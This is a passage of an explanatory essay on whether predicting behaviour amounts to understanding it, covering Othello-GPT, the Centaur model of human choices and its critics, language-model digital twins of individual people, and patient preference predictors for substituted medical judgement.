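Othello-GPT, the small model that learned to predict legal moves, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), who trained it, found in *Emergent World Representations* that altering its internal record of the board changed its predictions to match. This worked even for boards that can't occur in legal play. Scored against these boards, its predictions averaged 2.59 errors before the alteration and 0.06 after. A model that had only stored common sequences of moves would have had none that led to these boards.

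Researchers at first needed a fairly complicated program to read the board from the model. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that this was because they had looked for black and white discs. The model instead records whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, and a simple linear formula is enough to read the board in those terms.

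Vafa and colleagues trained their own Othello models and reached a less favourable conclusion. When they fine-tuned one to draw the board, it often placed discs wrongly, but the wrong board allowed the same legal moves as the right one. The model had recovered as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move. Some of this knowledge transferred to new tasks. After fine-tuning, a transformer already trained to predict moves correctly identified the player with more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch.

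The Othello and orbit results are compatible. The Othello model has to track the discs because their positions determine which moves are legal, but the orbit model can continue an ellipse without learning the law of gravity. The critics' first premise, that next-word prediction yields only correlations, is therefore too general. What a model learns depends on whether there is an easier way to make the same predictions, and there often is when the model is predicting people.

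### Barometers, measles and late dinners

Philosophers argued about whether prediction amounts to explanation long before transformer models existed. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim held that the two have the same form. An astronomer explains an eclipse by deducing it from laws of nature and the earlier positions of the sun, earth and moon, and predicts one by making the same deduction before it happens.

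The standard counterexample is the barometer. People can usually predict a storm from a sharp drop in its reading, but the drop doesn't explain the storm, because low air pressure causes both. Pushing the needle down by hand won't bring rain. Dana's curt messages are like the barometer reading if stress makes her both curt and likely to cancel. Hempel later left open whether every good prediction is an explanation, and discussed the small spots inside the cheeks that allow a doctor to predict measles.

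He still held that every good explanation could have served as a prediction. Michael Scriven objected with the case of paresis, a form of brain damage that only people with untreated syphilis develop. Syphilis explains why a patient has paresis, but most people with untreated syphilis never get it, so a doctor couldn't have predicted it. Explanations of what people do are often like this. Losing her job explains why Ruth wanted whisky, but Sam, who knew she had lost it, would have put the chance that she'd want whisky at only one in ten.

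In *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010), the statistician Galit Shmueli argued that the two aims can call for different models of the same data. A model's expected squared error on new cases has three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

A model's prediction error comes from noise, bias and variance. Noise is the part no model could predict, bias is how far the model is wrong on average, and variance is how much its predictions would change if it were fitted to a different sample. A researcher who wants to explain something tries to remove bias, while one who wants to predict may accept some bias if doing so reduces variance enough to lower the total error.

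Suppose rain makes Dana one minute later for dinner, but Theo has seen her arrive in the rain so rarely that his estimate of the effect is typically off by two minutes. Including rain in his forecast adds 2² = 4 to his expected squared error on rainy evenings, while ignoring it adds only 1² = 1, so he will predict better with a model that leaves out a real cause. Shmueli's point is also a warning for psychologists, because a theory that never predicts anything new may be wrong without anyone noticing.

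### Ten million choices

The largest attempt to predict what people do in experiments is Centaur. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. They wrote out each participant's session as text and named the collection Psych-101. In one experiment, for example, the text states the task, which is to learn which trees grow best in two gardens, and then describes each tree, the key the participant pressed to plant or reject it, and the points that followed.

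Centaur is a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned on records of psychology experiments. Fine-tuning added new weights, equal in number to 0.15% of the original weights. Training penalized only errors in predicting participants' choices, so Centaur learned to predict which key a person would press, not how the instructions would continue.

The score is the same penalty that developers use to train language models. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They compared it with Llama before fine-tuning and with 14 models from psychology and statistics, most of them built for a particular kind of task. They also tested it on experiments that were not in the training data. In one, participants had to learn which choices lead to treasure. The training data included this task with a story about spaceships, which the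 new experiment replaced with a story about magic carpets. Another experiment offered three options, while the closest one in the training data offered two. A third used logic problems based on the entrance exam for American law schools, although Psych-101 contained no experiments on logical reasoning.

| Average penalty (lower is better) | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
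| New participants, known experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic problems | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

A penalty of 0.44 corresponds to giving the actual choice a probability of about 64%, and 0.56 to about 57%. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues could compare them. In the table, Llama predicted new participants' choices almost as well as the specialised models did, even though it had not been trained on these experiments.

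The comparison was somewhat unfair to the psychologists. They normally adjust a model to each person, but here each model had to use the same settings for everyone. For the task with the third option, those settings even had to come from the version with two. Centaur can adapt its predictions because its input includes everything a participant has done so far in the session. Its critics mainly targeted this ability.

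### Predicting without the instructions

If Centaur predicts choices by understanding the task, it should do badly when the text no longer describes the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where it had done best. In one condition, they deleted the instructions. In another, they replaced them with an instruction to always answer J, whatever else the text contained. In the third, they deleted everything except the keys the participant had pressed.

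Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks when it was given no instructions or the false ones. Given only the list of key presses, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial patterns in the answers, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate, and doesn't truly understand instructions. But Centaur did better with the original text than in any of these conditions, so it made some use of the instructions.

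The order to answer J is a poor test. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and after a few trials the text shows the participant also pressing other keys. A psychologist who read the same record would conclude that the person was ignoring the order, and would predict accordingly. The list of bare key presses is a better test because it removes everything the choices were about. Success on that test shows how much of a person's behaviour in these experiments one can predict without knowing what the person is doing.

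Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu reached a similar conclusion in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025). Centaur outperformed specialised models when they gave it no task, but did worse than such models on other tasks when they removed the history of choices. A person's earlier choices are legitimate evidence, and Theo uses them when he expects Dana to be late. But a model can use them to score well and still miss the effects the experiments were designed to measure.

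Neither result explains everything Centaur can do. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* points out that Liu and Ding didn't address Centaur's success with new participants and unfamiliar scenarios. People's tendency to repeat themselves would also help with some of those predictions, but nobody has worked out how many.

### Letting Centaur make the choices

Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The left one pays out more often for the first 50 rounds, and the right one does after that. She plays left for 55 rounds, notices the change and plays right for the other 45. The rule "she will do the same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of her last 99 choices. But a simulated player that chose by this rule would never switch machines.

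Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, used this difference to test Centaur. They let it play as a participant and fed its own choices back to it. In a game like the one above, it adapted only weakly when the odds reversed, and in some runs it kept playing the same machine to the end. Llama predicted choices in this game less accurately, but when it played, its switching was more like a human's. Fine-tuning had apparently improved the model's predictions but made its play less human. However, the choices the models had to predict came from a standard learning formula, so this comparison involved no human data.

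In another game, people explore an unfamiliar machine more when they have six rounds left than when they have one, since they can still use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur didn't reproduce this effect. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur's overall score and amount of exploration in the same game were similar to people's, but Namazova and colleagues looked at how often it made the better choice from round to round. A model can match people's totals without making its choices the way they do. On a card-sorting test that wasn't part of its training, Centaur made far more errors than people when the sorting rule changed.

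Science (2025) reported that other critics had found Centaur performing feats no human could manage. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues got it to recall up to 256 digits, where people commonly manage about seven, and to give reaction times of one millisecond. These failures are evidence against using Centaur in place of people in just any experiment, but weaker evidence against it on the tasks it was trained on.

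### A model without a theory

Even if Centaur behaved exactly like a person, some critics would deny that it explains anything. Bowers compares it to a digital clock that shows the same time as an analogue one but works differently. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, he and his colleagues accept that Psych-101 is a valuable resource but object to treating Centaur as a contribution to a theory of the mind. According to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, they complain that Centaur is "theory-free" and lacks severe testing.

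*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Centaur proposes no mechanisms, and the same method would probably work on any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not they came from people. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur predicted people's choices in economic games with 64% accuracy but those of an artificial player with only 35%. This shows that the trained model is tuned to people, but it doesn't answer the objection, because someone could train the same network on artificial players instead.

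Binz and colleagues partly agree with these critics, since they describe turning Centaur into a theory as the next step. They also showed how Centaur might help with this. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts of varying reliability had rated as good or bad. Binz and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to generate an explanation of the choices. The proposed rule was that people pick the product with more good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fitted the choices better than the theories in the original study, but not as well as Centaur, which scored 72.5 to the rule's 181.7 on a measure where lower is better.

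Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So people don't use the best expert only to break ties. When they replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, the score improved to 71.7. This theory can be stated in one sentence, and it did as well as Centaur, a network with 70 billion weights. Centaur hadn't explained people's choices, but its predictions had helped the researchers find the ones their first rule couldn't explain.

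*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models propose theories and design experiments to decide between them. Some of the same researchers built it with Younes Strittmatter, who had worked on Namazova and colleagues' critique. Centaur made all the choices in place of human participants. After 25 rounds, the researchers tested the two surviving theories on ten experiments with real people. The better one was typically off by about 14 percentage points when it predicted how many people would choose a given product, compared with about 33 for a classic theory that people decide by the most reliable rating that differs between the products.

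The winning theory holds that people go through the ratings from most to least reliable and stop if one difference stands out from the others. If none does, they weigh all the ratings together. Researchers can test this claim about how people choose and could find it false. Jagadish and colleagues think an imperfect stand-in was good enough because Centaur's choices only had to distinguish between theories the way people's choices do, and Centaur didn't have to get every choice right. They also chose a task in which the habit of relying on earlier choices could do little harm, because participants received no feedback and each choice was independent of the last.

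### No Newton for human choice

Vafa and colleagues knew that the strange formulas they found in the orbit model's forces were wrong. They could also show that a simple method recovered the right law from the true masses and positions. Psychologists can't check Centaur this way. Their own models each cover a few kinds of task, often disagree and mostly predict worse than Centaur. Critics can show that Centaur departs from what people do, but nobody can look inside it for the law of human choice without first deciding what that law would be.

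There may not be a single law behind human choices. Gravity works the same way everywhere, while people choosing between products may use one strategy when they are in a hurry and another when they have time. A model made up of many separate rules might therefore describe a person fairly accurately, even though it would be a bad model of the solar system. Finding such rules inside Centaur would be weaker evidence that it doesn't understand people than the five formulas were that the orbit model hadn't found Newton's law.

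Researchers can still test such a model without an agreed theory by changing the situation and comparing the model's behavior with people's. One such test reversed the odds on two slot machines and revealed a weakness that did not show in Centaur's average score. If Centaur passed many such tests, it would have causal knowledge by Woodward's standard, even if nobody could state the law it was using.

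Any knowledge Centaur has of people would cover only a narrow part of life. The participants in Psych-101 mostly pressed keys, often to earn points in games researchers had invented. Binz and colleagues note that the data largely leave out information such as age and personality, which they hope to add. For now, Centaur predicts what a participant will do mainly from the choices they made in the last hour or so.

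## Language models built to answer as a particular person

Other researchers have given language models much more information about a person than a record of key presses. They supplied, for example, the person's life story or answers to hundreds of questions, then asked the model how that person would answer a new question. They call a model set up this way a digital twin. Unlike Sally and Mary, the people in these studies are real, so researchers can compare each twin's answers with the person's own.

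### Two hours of someone's life

In *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, Park, Zou and colleagues used language models to build twins of 1,052 adults in the United States. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours, asking first for their life story and then about topics such as race and politics, and making up its own follow-up questions. The participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey on politics, religion, family and work, twice, two weeks apart. Using the interviews, the twins predicted the participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants repeated them.

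That figure is the share of answers a twin gets right divided by the share of their own answers that people repeat two weeks later. To judge whether 85% is impressive, we need to know what someone would score without reading any interviews. Park, Zou and colleagues provide this comparison in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, revised November 2026), where they also rebuilt the twins with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often each method picked a participant's exact answer to 150 survey questions.

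| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Giving everyone the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Twin with age, sex, race, party and ideology | 60.4% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model with the same information, fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

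Giving everyone the most common answer would score about 75% on the original ratio, since 59.3 is about 75% of 79.5. So most of the 85% requires no knowledge of any individual. How much a twin improves on the most common answer is more informative. Matching a person's own consistency would take an improvement of about 20 percentage points. A twin based on age, sex, race and politics improves on the most common answer by only one point, a twin based on the interview by ten, and a twin based on both the interview and survey answers by more than 13.

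Those 13 points do reflect knowledge of particular people. Park and colleagues also ran the model with no information about anyone, which produced a generic set of answers. The twins with only demographic facts agreed with the generic answers more often than with their own person (75% versus 61% of the time). The twins with interviews and survey answers agreed more often with their own person (73% versus 64%).

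Few of the twins' correct answers can have come straight from the interview. The researchers had removed 27 survey questions that the interview also asked. For the remaining questions, the interviews stated the answer in about one case in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. Someone who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably has no supervisor at work. The brother of the woman who gave up dairy makes the same kind of inference when he predicts her answer about a leather jacket. What the participants said mattered much more than how they said it. Twins that had only a bullet-point summary of the interview still got 68.7% right.

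But a high score doesn't prove that a twin makes such inferences. Park and colleagues also trained decision trees, a standard statistical method, to predict each answer from the person's demographics and other survey answers. The trees don't process the wording of questions or use any knowledge about students or supervisors. They got 72.6% of answers right, almost exactly the same as the best twins built with Claude. The trees had an advantage, though, because they were trained on about 840 other participants' answers to the question they were predicting, while Claude was given no other participant's answers. When trained on only 200 participants, the trees got 69.8% right.

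Fine-tuning gave the best result. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller open model, on other participants' interviews and answers, which raised its score from 69.0% to 75.2%. When they trained the same model on answers and demographic facts alone, it scored only 62.2%. Training on data from a thousand other people therefore helped mainly when the model also had a lot of information about the person whose answers it was predicting.

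### What an accuracy of 0.748 means

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much less encouraging results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They wanted an independent test because companies had begun to sell digital twins. Three members of Park's team co-founded one of these companies, Simile, after the original study, and it has raised $100 million.

Peng and colleagues used an existing group of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and background. They gave GPT-4.1 all of each person's answers and had it respond as that person. Then 1,784 of the people returned for 19 new studies, which covered 164 outcomes the researchers had registered in advance, such as willingness to share a specific news article or apply for a specific job.

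They scored each guess by how close it came to the person's answer:

accuracy = 1 − |guess − answer| / range

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin guesses 6, the guess is off by one point out of a range of 6, so it scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.833. Completely wrong guesses are rare on such a scale, so even random guessing gets a respectable score.

| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation across people |
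|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is weak evidence that a model has a good grasp of a particular person, because the same model scored 0.734 without information about anyone. Giving it 500 of a person's answers brought its average guess closer to the person's actual response by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The difference between twins given all of this information and those given only demographic facts was small enough to be chance.

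The last column measures something else. It takes one question at a time and asks whether the people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers. A correlation of 0.197 accounts for about 4% of the differences between people. (The model that knew nothing scored slightly above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

By this measure the 500 answers did help, and Peng and colleagues explain how they could do so without improving accuracy. Suppose two people of the same age and background rate how little control they feel they have, and one answers 2 and the other 4. Twins given only their demographics might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. All four guesses are off by one point, so accuracy is the same, but only the full twins' answers show which person feels less in control. The result was similar in one of the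 studies, where the full data raised the correlation on a question about lack of control from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

### Correlating across questions or across people

Twin studies sometimes report much higher correlations than 0.197. Peng and colleagues point out that the original study by Park and colleagues did, but calculated them across questions for each person instead of across people for each question. In an invented example that shows how much this matters, three people rate three statements from 1 to 7, and a model guesses each statement's average rating for everyone.

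| Statement | Dana | Theo | Ruth | Model's guess for each of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty matters to me | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| I enjoy parties | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| I trust politicians | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Down each person's column, the model's guesses correlate strongly with the answers, at 0.94 for Dana, 0.99 for Theo and 0.87 for Ruth, because all three care more about honesty than they trust politicians. Its average accuracy is 0.89. But along each row, the model gives the same guess for everyone, so its guesses don't show that Ruth enjoys parties more than Dana does, or any other difference between the three. Peng and colleagues count the correlation along a row as zero when all the guesses are the same.

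In the revised study by Park and colleagues, participants played five games for money, deciding, for instance, how much to give to a stranger or whether to cooperate with one. The choices of language-model twins given only demographic facts correlated with their participants' choices at 0.56 across the five games, but at only 0.04 across people within each game. These twins predicted fairly well which games lead people to part with more money, but they barely predicted who is generous. Adding the interview and survey answers lowered the first correlation to 0.45 and raised the second to 0.11. On average, neither kind of twin predicted people's choices more closely than guessing the group's average did.

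If a study's digital twins were shuffled so that each answered for the wrong person, the average answer and the effect of an experiment would stay the same, but we would learn nothing from the twins about the people they were supposed to represent. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) use this possibility in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* to explain why a twin can look realistic and be of little use. They reconstructed 12 behavioural studies with twins based on the same 500 answers. The twins could reproduce the average effects but gave little information about which people differed from the average.

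On the survey, however, Park and colleagues' best twins did well across people too. On questions with ordered options, such as "too much", "about right" and "too little", the twins' answers correlated with their person's at 0.64, compared with 0.76 for participants' own answers two weeks apart. These figures estimate how closely the attitudes behind the answers agree, which usually gives a higher number than comparing the answers directly. They therefore aren't strictly comparable with Peng and colleagues' 0.197, but the gap is too large for the method alone to explain.

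The most likely explanation is that the new questions were closer to the information the twins were given. The General Social Survey asks about abortion in seven different circumstances, and some of those answers are a good basis for predicting the others. Peng and colleagues collected information about people's personality and abilities, then asked them to rate news articles and consider job offers. Similarly, someone who knows a friend's views on abortion may not know whether she would share a certain article. Park and colleagues' correlations were as low as Peng's in the games for money, the part of their test furthest from the interview and the survey.

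### The typical answer and the actual one

A digital twin can predict a person's answers better than the group average does and still capture little that is specific to that person, because it may be predicting what similar people tend to say. Swann and Gill used random pairings of partners to separate what people knew about their own partner from what they knew about similar people.

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, published in November 2026, Suchecki and Florès distinguished a person's own answers from the typical answers for someone with their attributes. They took 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini profiles of these people's attributes, including country and personal values, and had the models answer 15 questions about attitudes for each person. From the human data, they also estimated the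 typical answer for each profile, meaning the average that people with those attributes would give.

| Whose answers | Correlation with the typical answer for the profile | Correlation with the person's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| The person | 0.44 | – |

The models gave answers closer to the typical one than the real people did. People who share a profile answer a survey somewhat differently from one another, while the models behaved more like an experienced pollster who reads the profile and works out what such a person would probably say. Asking the same model again didn't reproduce these differences, since its answers varied from run to run only about 12% as much as answers vary among people with the same profile.

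The figures in the table also put a limit on what this study could have found. The profile accounts for 19.2% of the variation in people's answers, and the square root of 0.192 is 0.44. So even a perfect predictor that saw only the profile would correlate with the person at no more than about 0.44. A predictor that isn't perfect falls short in proportion:

correlation with the person ≈ correlation with the typical answer × 0.44

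That gives 0.26 for Gemini and 0.24 for GPT-5-mini, close to the 0.28 and 0.26 that Suchecki and Florès observed. The models had information only about the type of person they were answering as. Like a friend who hasn't heard that Ruth lost her job, they lacked the information to do much better. But they also used the profile less well than they could have, relying too heavily on a few attributes, especially personal values. The profile determined their answers two to three times as strongly as it determines people's.

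A model given the fact that the woman who gave up dairy avoids what harms animals can predict that she will refuse milk, leather and most desserts, and it will be right nearly all the time. But it will also predict that she refuses her grandmother's cheesecake, which she always eats. Predicting that correctly requires information about her and her grandmother that doesn't follow from her being the kind of person who cares about animals.

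The more important question is therefore whether a twin with enough information can predict how a person differs from their demographic type, and the evidence is mixed. Peng and colleagues found that their full twins' answers were much closer to those of twins with only demographic facts than to those of the real people, even though the full twins had 500 answers to work with. When Park and colleagues repeated this comparison, their best twins agreed with the person slightly more often than with the demographic prediction, 73% against 69%. When these twins departed from the demographic prediction, they matched the person 64% of the time. So a twin given a two-hour life-story interview and a survey can sometimes predict where someone differs from their type, though the margin is small for that much information.

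### Sending a twin to meet a stranger

Choosing an option on a survey is a narrow test of whether a model can stand in for somebody. In *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI twins hold conversations. Some matchmaking services already do this so that people can find out whom they might get on with before they meet.

The researchers used recordings of video calls in which strangers talked for at least 25 minutes and then rated how much they liked each other, from 1 to 7. Many people had taken part in several calls, so the researchers could set aside one call each for 710 people (355 pairs) and build each person's twin from their other calls. Each twin received a card with the person's age, sex, education and personality scores, along with about 1,200 words the person had said to others. Each pair of twins then held a first conversation four times, and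 a language model given each person's card answered the liking question on that person's behalf.

The ratings after these simulated conversations had a correlation of 0.277 with how much the real pair had liked each other. When the same model read a transcript of the pair's real call, the correlation was 0.321, so the simulated conversation preserved most of what the model could get from the real one. The correlation vanished when the researchers substituted a conversation between a different pair's twins, so the conversation between the pair's own twins evidently carried some information about how well the two people would get on. A simple statistical formula that used the pair's questionnaires and their ratings of earlier partners still did better, with a correlation of 0.330.

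The twins did much worse at representing one person. In 223 of the pairs, one person had liked the other more, and the twins identified that person only 53% to 54% of the time, barely better than chance. They also gave lower ratings than their owners, averaging about 4.4 compared with 6.0. When the researchers gave each twin its owner's ratings of earlier partners, its ratings moved to about the right level. But the twin then mostly repeated the owner's usual rating, and its answers depended less on the conversation.

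Trying to make the twins sound more like their owners did not help. Ye and colleagues trained the model on people's speech and adjusted its internal activity towards each person's style. With both changes, the correlation with real liking fell from 0.277 to 0.094. The altered twins often got stuck repeating whole sentences, so this was a poor test of whether imitating someone's voice well would help. It does show that developers can't assume that training a twin on how a person talks will improve its judgment.

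Further training on people's judgments looked more promising. The researchers fitted a small statistical model on 574 other calls to predict an owner's rating of a call from the twin's impressions of it and the owner's past ratings. Including the twin's impressions raised the correlation with people's individual ratings from 0.204 to 0.260, although the uncertainty is just large enough that there may have been no improvement. Past ratings alone worked as well for telling which of two people had liked the other more.

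A 1,200-word card leaves out most of what a friend would know, and there were only one to three past ratings per owner to learn from. Other projects collect more data, such as Mind Mapper, which predicts behaviour from weeks of recorded talk. Park and colleagues suggest adding records of what people do, such as their everyday computer use, because the games for money showed that how people describe themselves poorly predicts how they act when something is at stake.

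### Inconsistent people, absent friends and older models

A twin can't be expected to match an answer that the person would change next week. Park and colleagues' participants gave the same answer again only about 80% of the time, while twins built with Claude Opus 5.5 repeated their own answers about 95% of the time. Statisticians have a standard way of allowing for such inconsistency, which Charles Spearman introduced:

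corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(consistency of the person × consistency of the twin)

For the survey questions with ordered options, the observed correlation was 0.64, and the two consistencies were 0.76 and about 0.98. The corrected correlation is 0.74, so the twins would look noticeably better if people always answered the same way. For the games, the correlation across people remains low even after correction. It rises only from 0.11 to 0.19 for twins with the interview, so most of the shortfall there comes from information the twins lack.

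None of these studies asked participants' friends or spouses to predict their answers to the same questions. That leaves a serious gap in the critics' argument, whose fourth premise is that people who know someone understand that person better than a predictor does. Swann and Gill's data on couples can't fill it, because their scores measured agreement across the items of a questionnaire, while Peng and colleagues' 0.197 was measured across people. A fair test would have a spouse, a friend and a digital twin predict the same person's answers to the same new questions, and then score all three across people.

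Most of the twins also ran on models that were smaller or older than the best models of late 2026. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini are light versions of larger models, and Ye and colleagues used a single open model with 27 billion parameters. Better models may produce better twins, but so far they have mostly improved guesses about people in general. When Park and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5, accuracy on the survey rose by about four percentage points on average. The twins with interviews and survey answers gained hardly more than those with only demographic facts, and predictions of how people played the games for money did not clearly improve. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the 500 answers, and Centaur. None beat ordinary GPT-4.1 overall, which reached a correlation across people of 0.232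 at its best setting.

Nearly all of these tests also offer the twin a list of answers or a scale. They show whether it can tell that Ruth is more likely than Theo to agree with a statement somebody else wrote, but not whether it could work out what she means when she texts "order me a double". A twin that had learned from 500 of her answers that she never drinks might well get that wrong.

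## Algorithms and relatives predicting what a silent patient would want

In hospitals, doctors and families sometimes have to act on a prediction of what a patient who can't speak would want. A mistake may keep her alive against her will, or let her die when she would have wanted to live. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) describe S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stops one morning at home. An ambulance crew revives her, but the lack of oxygen has severely damaged her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and her parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

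The usual standard for such decisions is substituted judgement, which means choosing what S would choose if she could. Most US states direct doctors to a surrogate, who decides for the patient. If she hasn't named one, the doctors go down a fixed list of relatives. Part of the reason for asking relatives is premise 4, that people who know someone understand what makes that person speak and act.

### Right about two times in three

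Nobody can check what an unconscious patient wants, so researchers ask people who can still answer about imaginary cases. A typical question is what you would want if a stroke had left you in a coma for months, unable to breathe without a machine, and your heart then stopped. The patient answers, and the surrogate separately predicts the answer. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) report a review of 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

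Surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than those next in line by law, and surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than those who hadn't. The couples in Eyal and colleagues' experiment did predict each other much better after asking, but they had asked about the same statements they then had to predict. A surrogate who has talked with a patient about "not ending up on machines" may still not know whether the patient would want antibiotics for pneumonia.

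Earp and colleagues write that surrogates do only slightly better than chance. Surrogates' 68% accuracy is clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question, but chance is the wrong comparison. People largely agree about some treatments, so anyone who knew the majority view could do well without ever having met the patient.

### Predicting from people like the patient

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would ask a large, representative sample of people which treatments they would want in various situations, and record characteristics such as age, sex and insurance status. A program would then estimate how likely a patient with given characteristics is to want a given treatment. Shalowitz and colleagues had earlier given the example of a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's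 disease who develops pneumonia. If 90% of similar men would refuse antibiotics, that is strong evidence that he would too.

Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a much cruder rule, which used nothing about the patient except the medical situation. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise refuses it. They based the rule on polls, including one in which 75% of 1,311 adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. (Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.)

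Two predictors can have equal scores while relying on different information, so the tie may not undermine premise 4, even though the rule gives the same answer for everyone in the same condition. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, suppose 80 would refuse a treatment and 20 would accept it.

| Predictor | Right about the 80 who refuse | Right about the 20 who accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
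| Rule that always predicts "refuse" | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Relatives who say "refuse" for 80% of patients, chosen at random | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| Relatives with some knowledge of the patient | 68 | 10 | 78 |

The relatives in the last row score slightly worse than the rule, but they recognise half of the patients who differ from the majority, while the rule gets all of them wrong. If S is one of the few young women who would want feeding to continue, only someone with information about S in particular can find that out. A total score doesn't show how often relatives recognise such patients, so a tie with the rule is weaker evidence against their understanding than it seems. It is good evidence that they often fail to use the majority view when they have no better information.

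### Training a model on the patient's own words

Earp and colleagues proposed their Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, to help patients who differ from the majority. Developers would fine-tune a language model on text by or about the patient, such as health records, emails, blog posts and questionnaire answers. Doctors or relatives could then ask this "digital psychological twin" about a treatment. It would also estimate how sure the patient was, how strongly she felt, and how she would want others to decide for her, since some people care more about sparing their family the decision than about which treatment they get.

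Developers could give medical records more influence than, say, shopping history by training the model on them more times. Ideally, developers would have the patient's consent, and the family would treat the prediction as one piece of evidence among others.

Nobody had tested such a system when Earp and colleagues published the idea. A team at the National University of Singapore is now developing one. According to NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the system will take people through scenarios to learn how the weight they give to longevity, comfort, independence and the burden on others changes with the situation.

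### What the tests measured

The largest test so far is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025), which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. It trained three models, none of them a language model: one on demographic facts, one on the kind of information found in health records, and one on richer information about individual preferences. All three predicted people's answers more accurately than those people's partners did, and the best accuracy was 70.6%.

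In Swiss survey data on the same question, 65.2% of respondents wanted resuscitation. If the proportion was similar in this study, predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right about 65% of the time, only five or six percentage points less than the best model. The demographic model was also more accurate than the partners, so a system can predict better than a partner without any information about the person's values.

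A language model has done about as well on a different task. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng gave GPT-4 some of a patient's choices between treatments and had it predict others, which it did correctly about 70% of the time. In an experiment that varied the number of sample choices, accuracy rose from 53% with five to 64% with ten and then levelled off. In a later abstract, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues note that it remains unclear whether language models can predict how individuals differ, rather than what patients choose on average.

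In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a later defence of the P4, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) cite a much higher figure, from the twins that Park and colleagues built from two-hour interviews. They suggest that "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85% is relative to the participants' own consistency, so it can't be compared directly with the surrogates' 68%, which is the share of answers they got right.

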